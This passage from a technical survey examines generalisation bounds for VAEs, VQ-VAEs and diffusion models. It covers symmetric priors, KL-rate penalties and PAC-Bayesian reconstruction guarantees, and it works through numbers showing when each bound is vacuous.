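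Their main theorem applies this idea to codes. Take n training and n test examples, encode all 2n inputs, and compare the joint distribution of the codes with a prior Q over all of them. For c classes,

average gap ≤ 2 √((2 · KL(all 2n codes ‖ Q) + c + 2) / n).

Q may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the codes of two examples with the same label does not change the probability it assigns to the codes. It therefore cannot depend on which examples of a class were in the training set. The theorem holds for every decoder. A more general version computes the KL divergence using a slightly blurred copy of the encoder and adds the resulting change in the gap, which keeps the bound finite for deterministic encoders.

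The coin-flip example shows why the test codes are needed. About 30,000 training images labelled 1 have the code 1, and about 30,000 test images labelled 1 have the code 0. A symmetric prior must spread its probability evenly over all arrangements of those codes, so the KL divergence is at least about 41,600 nats. The bound is then 2.4, which avoids a false guarantee.

A fixed standard Gaussian prior is symmetric, so the theorem covers the ordinary KL penalty. If the rate is R on both training and test inputs, the joint KL divergence is 2nR, and for large n the bound approaches

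4√R.

A lower rate reduces this bound, which gives the penalty some justification. But the bound is below 1 only if R is below 0.0625 nats, or 0.09 bits, and a rate that low allows at most about 23% accuracy on ten equal classes. More training data does not help, because n cancels. The theorem therefore cannot certify a useful ten-class classifier with a fixed Gaussian prior and no blurring.

Priors that adapt to the data can give a much tighter bound. If the codes of each class follow a single distribution across both training and test images, a separate prior for each class can bring the KL divergence close to zero. With ten classes and 60,000 training images, the bound is then 2.8 percentage points.

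Sefidgaran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional encoder and five learned Gaussian priors per class. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was about 2.5% better than with the variational information bottleneck's fixed prior. They had no access to test codes during training, so they updated the priors with moving averages as a partial substitute. The result supports learning the prior, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

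### Guarantees for autoencoders

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory bounds the loss of a randomly chosen predictor. The bound contains the KL divergence from the learned distribution over predictors to a prior chosen beforehand. Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*, bounded the reconstruction error on new data in this way. Their distributions are over the network weights, so the KL divergence in their bound is not the penalty on codes.

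In 2023, Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, in *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, treated the latent code itself as the random predictor. The KL penalty then appears directly in the bound. Let Δ be the largest distance between two inputs, and let L_e and L_d limit how much the encoder and decoder can magnify a change in what they receive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average distance between a new input and its reconstruction is at most

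training error + (n/λ)R + L_e L_d Δ + ln(1/δ)/λ + λΔ²/(8n),

where R is the rate on the n inputs and λ is a positive number chosen in advance. Setting λ = n corresponds to β = 1.

The proof holds for every encoder but only for a fixed decoder. Training fits the two together, so one has to compute the bound on inputs the model was not trained on. The bound therefore does not explain why a decoder should generalise from its training set.

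The bound is also loose. Even with the best λ, the second and last terms add up to Δ√(R/2), which is below the largest possible distance Δ only if the rate is below 2 nats. For the 20-dimensional MNIST model described earlier, with a rate of 20.2 nats, they add up to 3.2Δ. The term L_e L_d Δ alone is at least Δ for a perfect autoencoder, because returning every image unchanged requires L_e L_d to be at least 1. A more refined version replaces Δ in this term with the average distance between training images and new ones, but that average is still the error from returning a random training image.

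Mbacke and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the model's generated images, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound again contains the KL penalty, along with an extra term that penalises codes far from the prior. They give a convergence rate of 1/√n for λ close to √n. With that choice, however, the KL term becomes √n · R, so the whole bound converges at that rate only if R falls fast enough as n grows.

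#### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, include the decoder's own overfitting. Averaged over random training sets, their bound on the Wasserstein distance is

training error + √2 · s · √(R + G).

The number s measures how widely the distances between generated and real images vary. G is the information a reconstruction carries about its training image beyond what the code provides. It can be positive because the decoder's weights were trained on that image. An empty code makes R zero, but G can stay positive, so the bound accounts for a decoder that memorises training images.

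They conclude that ordinary training accounts for the encoder's generalisation through the KL penalty but not for the decoder's, and they suggest adding a penalty for the latter. They also describe their bound as tighter than that of Mbacke and colleagues. But if we know only that the distances lie between 0 and Δ, s can be as large as Δ/2. Even with G = 0, the second term is then Δ√(R/2) again, which does not shrink with more data when the rate R is fixed.

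For diffusion models, the same analysis treats the gradual addition of noise as the encoder. The KL term compares the fully noised image with the prior and approaches zero as the noising time T increases. For an image with 784 pixels and a mean square pixel value of 1, the term is about 3.9 nats when the original image contributes 1% of the variance, and 0.04 nats when it contributes 0.01%. The bound on the generator's term grows with T and shrinks as the training set grows, so the overall bound is lowest at an intermediate T.

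Chen and colleagues call these bounds non-vacuous and estimate them from training data alone. On a two-dimensional spiral with 200 training points, both the bound and the estimated KL divergence from the real to the generated distribution were lowest at an intermediate T, and the best samples came from values of T between 0.4 and 0.6. With only 16 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the bound was lowest near T = 0.8, but the test measures had no such optimum. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating those measures from limited data. The bounds seem useful for choosing T, but because a KL divergence has no maximum, there is no obvious value above which a bound on it becomes uninformative.

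#### Discrete codes

A vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, replaces each encoder output with an entry from a learned list called a codebook. Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, adapt the symmetric prior of Sefidgaran and colleagues to this model. If the squared reconstruction error is at most M, their first bound on the average gap is

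2M √(R + J/n) + M/√n.

R is the rate relative to a prior that does not depend on the data, and J compares the codes of training and test inputs jointly with a symmetric prior. With 128 codebook entries, a uniform prior and an encoder that always picks the nearest entry, R is ln 128, or 4.85 nats. The bound is then at least 4.4M for any amount of data. Futami and Fujisawa prove that even the best fixed prior does not generally make R approach zero as n grows. With that prior, R equals the mutual information, which must be above zero for the code to be useful.

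Their second bound removes R by using a prior that is symmetric under every reordering of the 2n inputs:

3M √(J′/n) + M/√n,

where J′ is the joint KL divergence from the codes to the new prior. J′ is at most the sum of two terms: the information that the encoder and codebook hold about the training set, and the information that the codes reveal about which inputs were used for training. These terms resemble the two in Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem, so a different proof supports the idea of combining weight information with code information. The bound approaches zero with more data if the encoder is simple enough and training does not make it depend too strongly on individual examples.

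Neither bound depends on the decoder. With 128 entries and 60,000 training images, each entry represents about 470 images on average, and the decoder produces only one output per entry, so even a very large decoder cannot memorise each image separately. In the MNIST experiments, adding a block of about 74,000 parameters to the decoder hardly changed the gap between training and test error. The bounds limit only this gap, so the decoder still has to be good enough to achieve a low training error.

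Futami and Fujisawa acknowledge that the second bound is hard to compute. A related bound depends only on the size of the encoder and grows as √(d_e d_z ln n / n), where d_e is the number of encoder weights and d_z is the dimension of a codebook entry. With a million weights, 64 dimensions and 60,000 images, that expression is about 108 before it is multiplied by M and other constants, so this bound is not informative either.

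The KL divergence to a fixed prior returns in their bound on generated images, which limits the squared Wasserstein distance, in its version based on squared distances, to

2 × training error + 4M√(2R) + 2M/√n.

Lowering the rate helps if it does not worsen reconstruction too much. But the squared distance cannot exceed M, and the middle term alone exceeds M unless R is below 0.031 nats. The proofs also require discrete codes, so they do not cover the Gaussian codes of a standard variational autoencoder.
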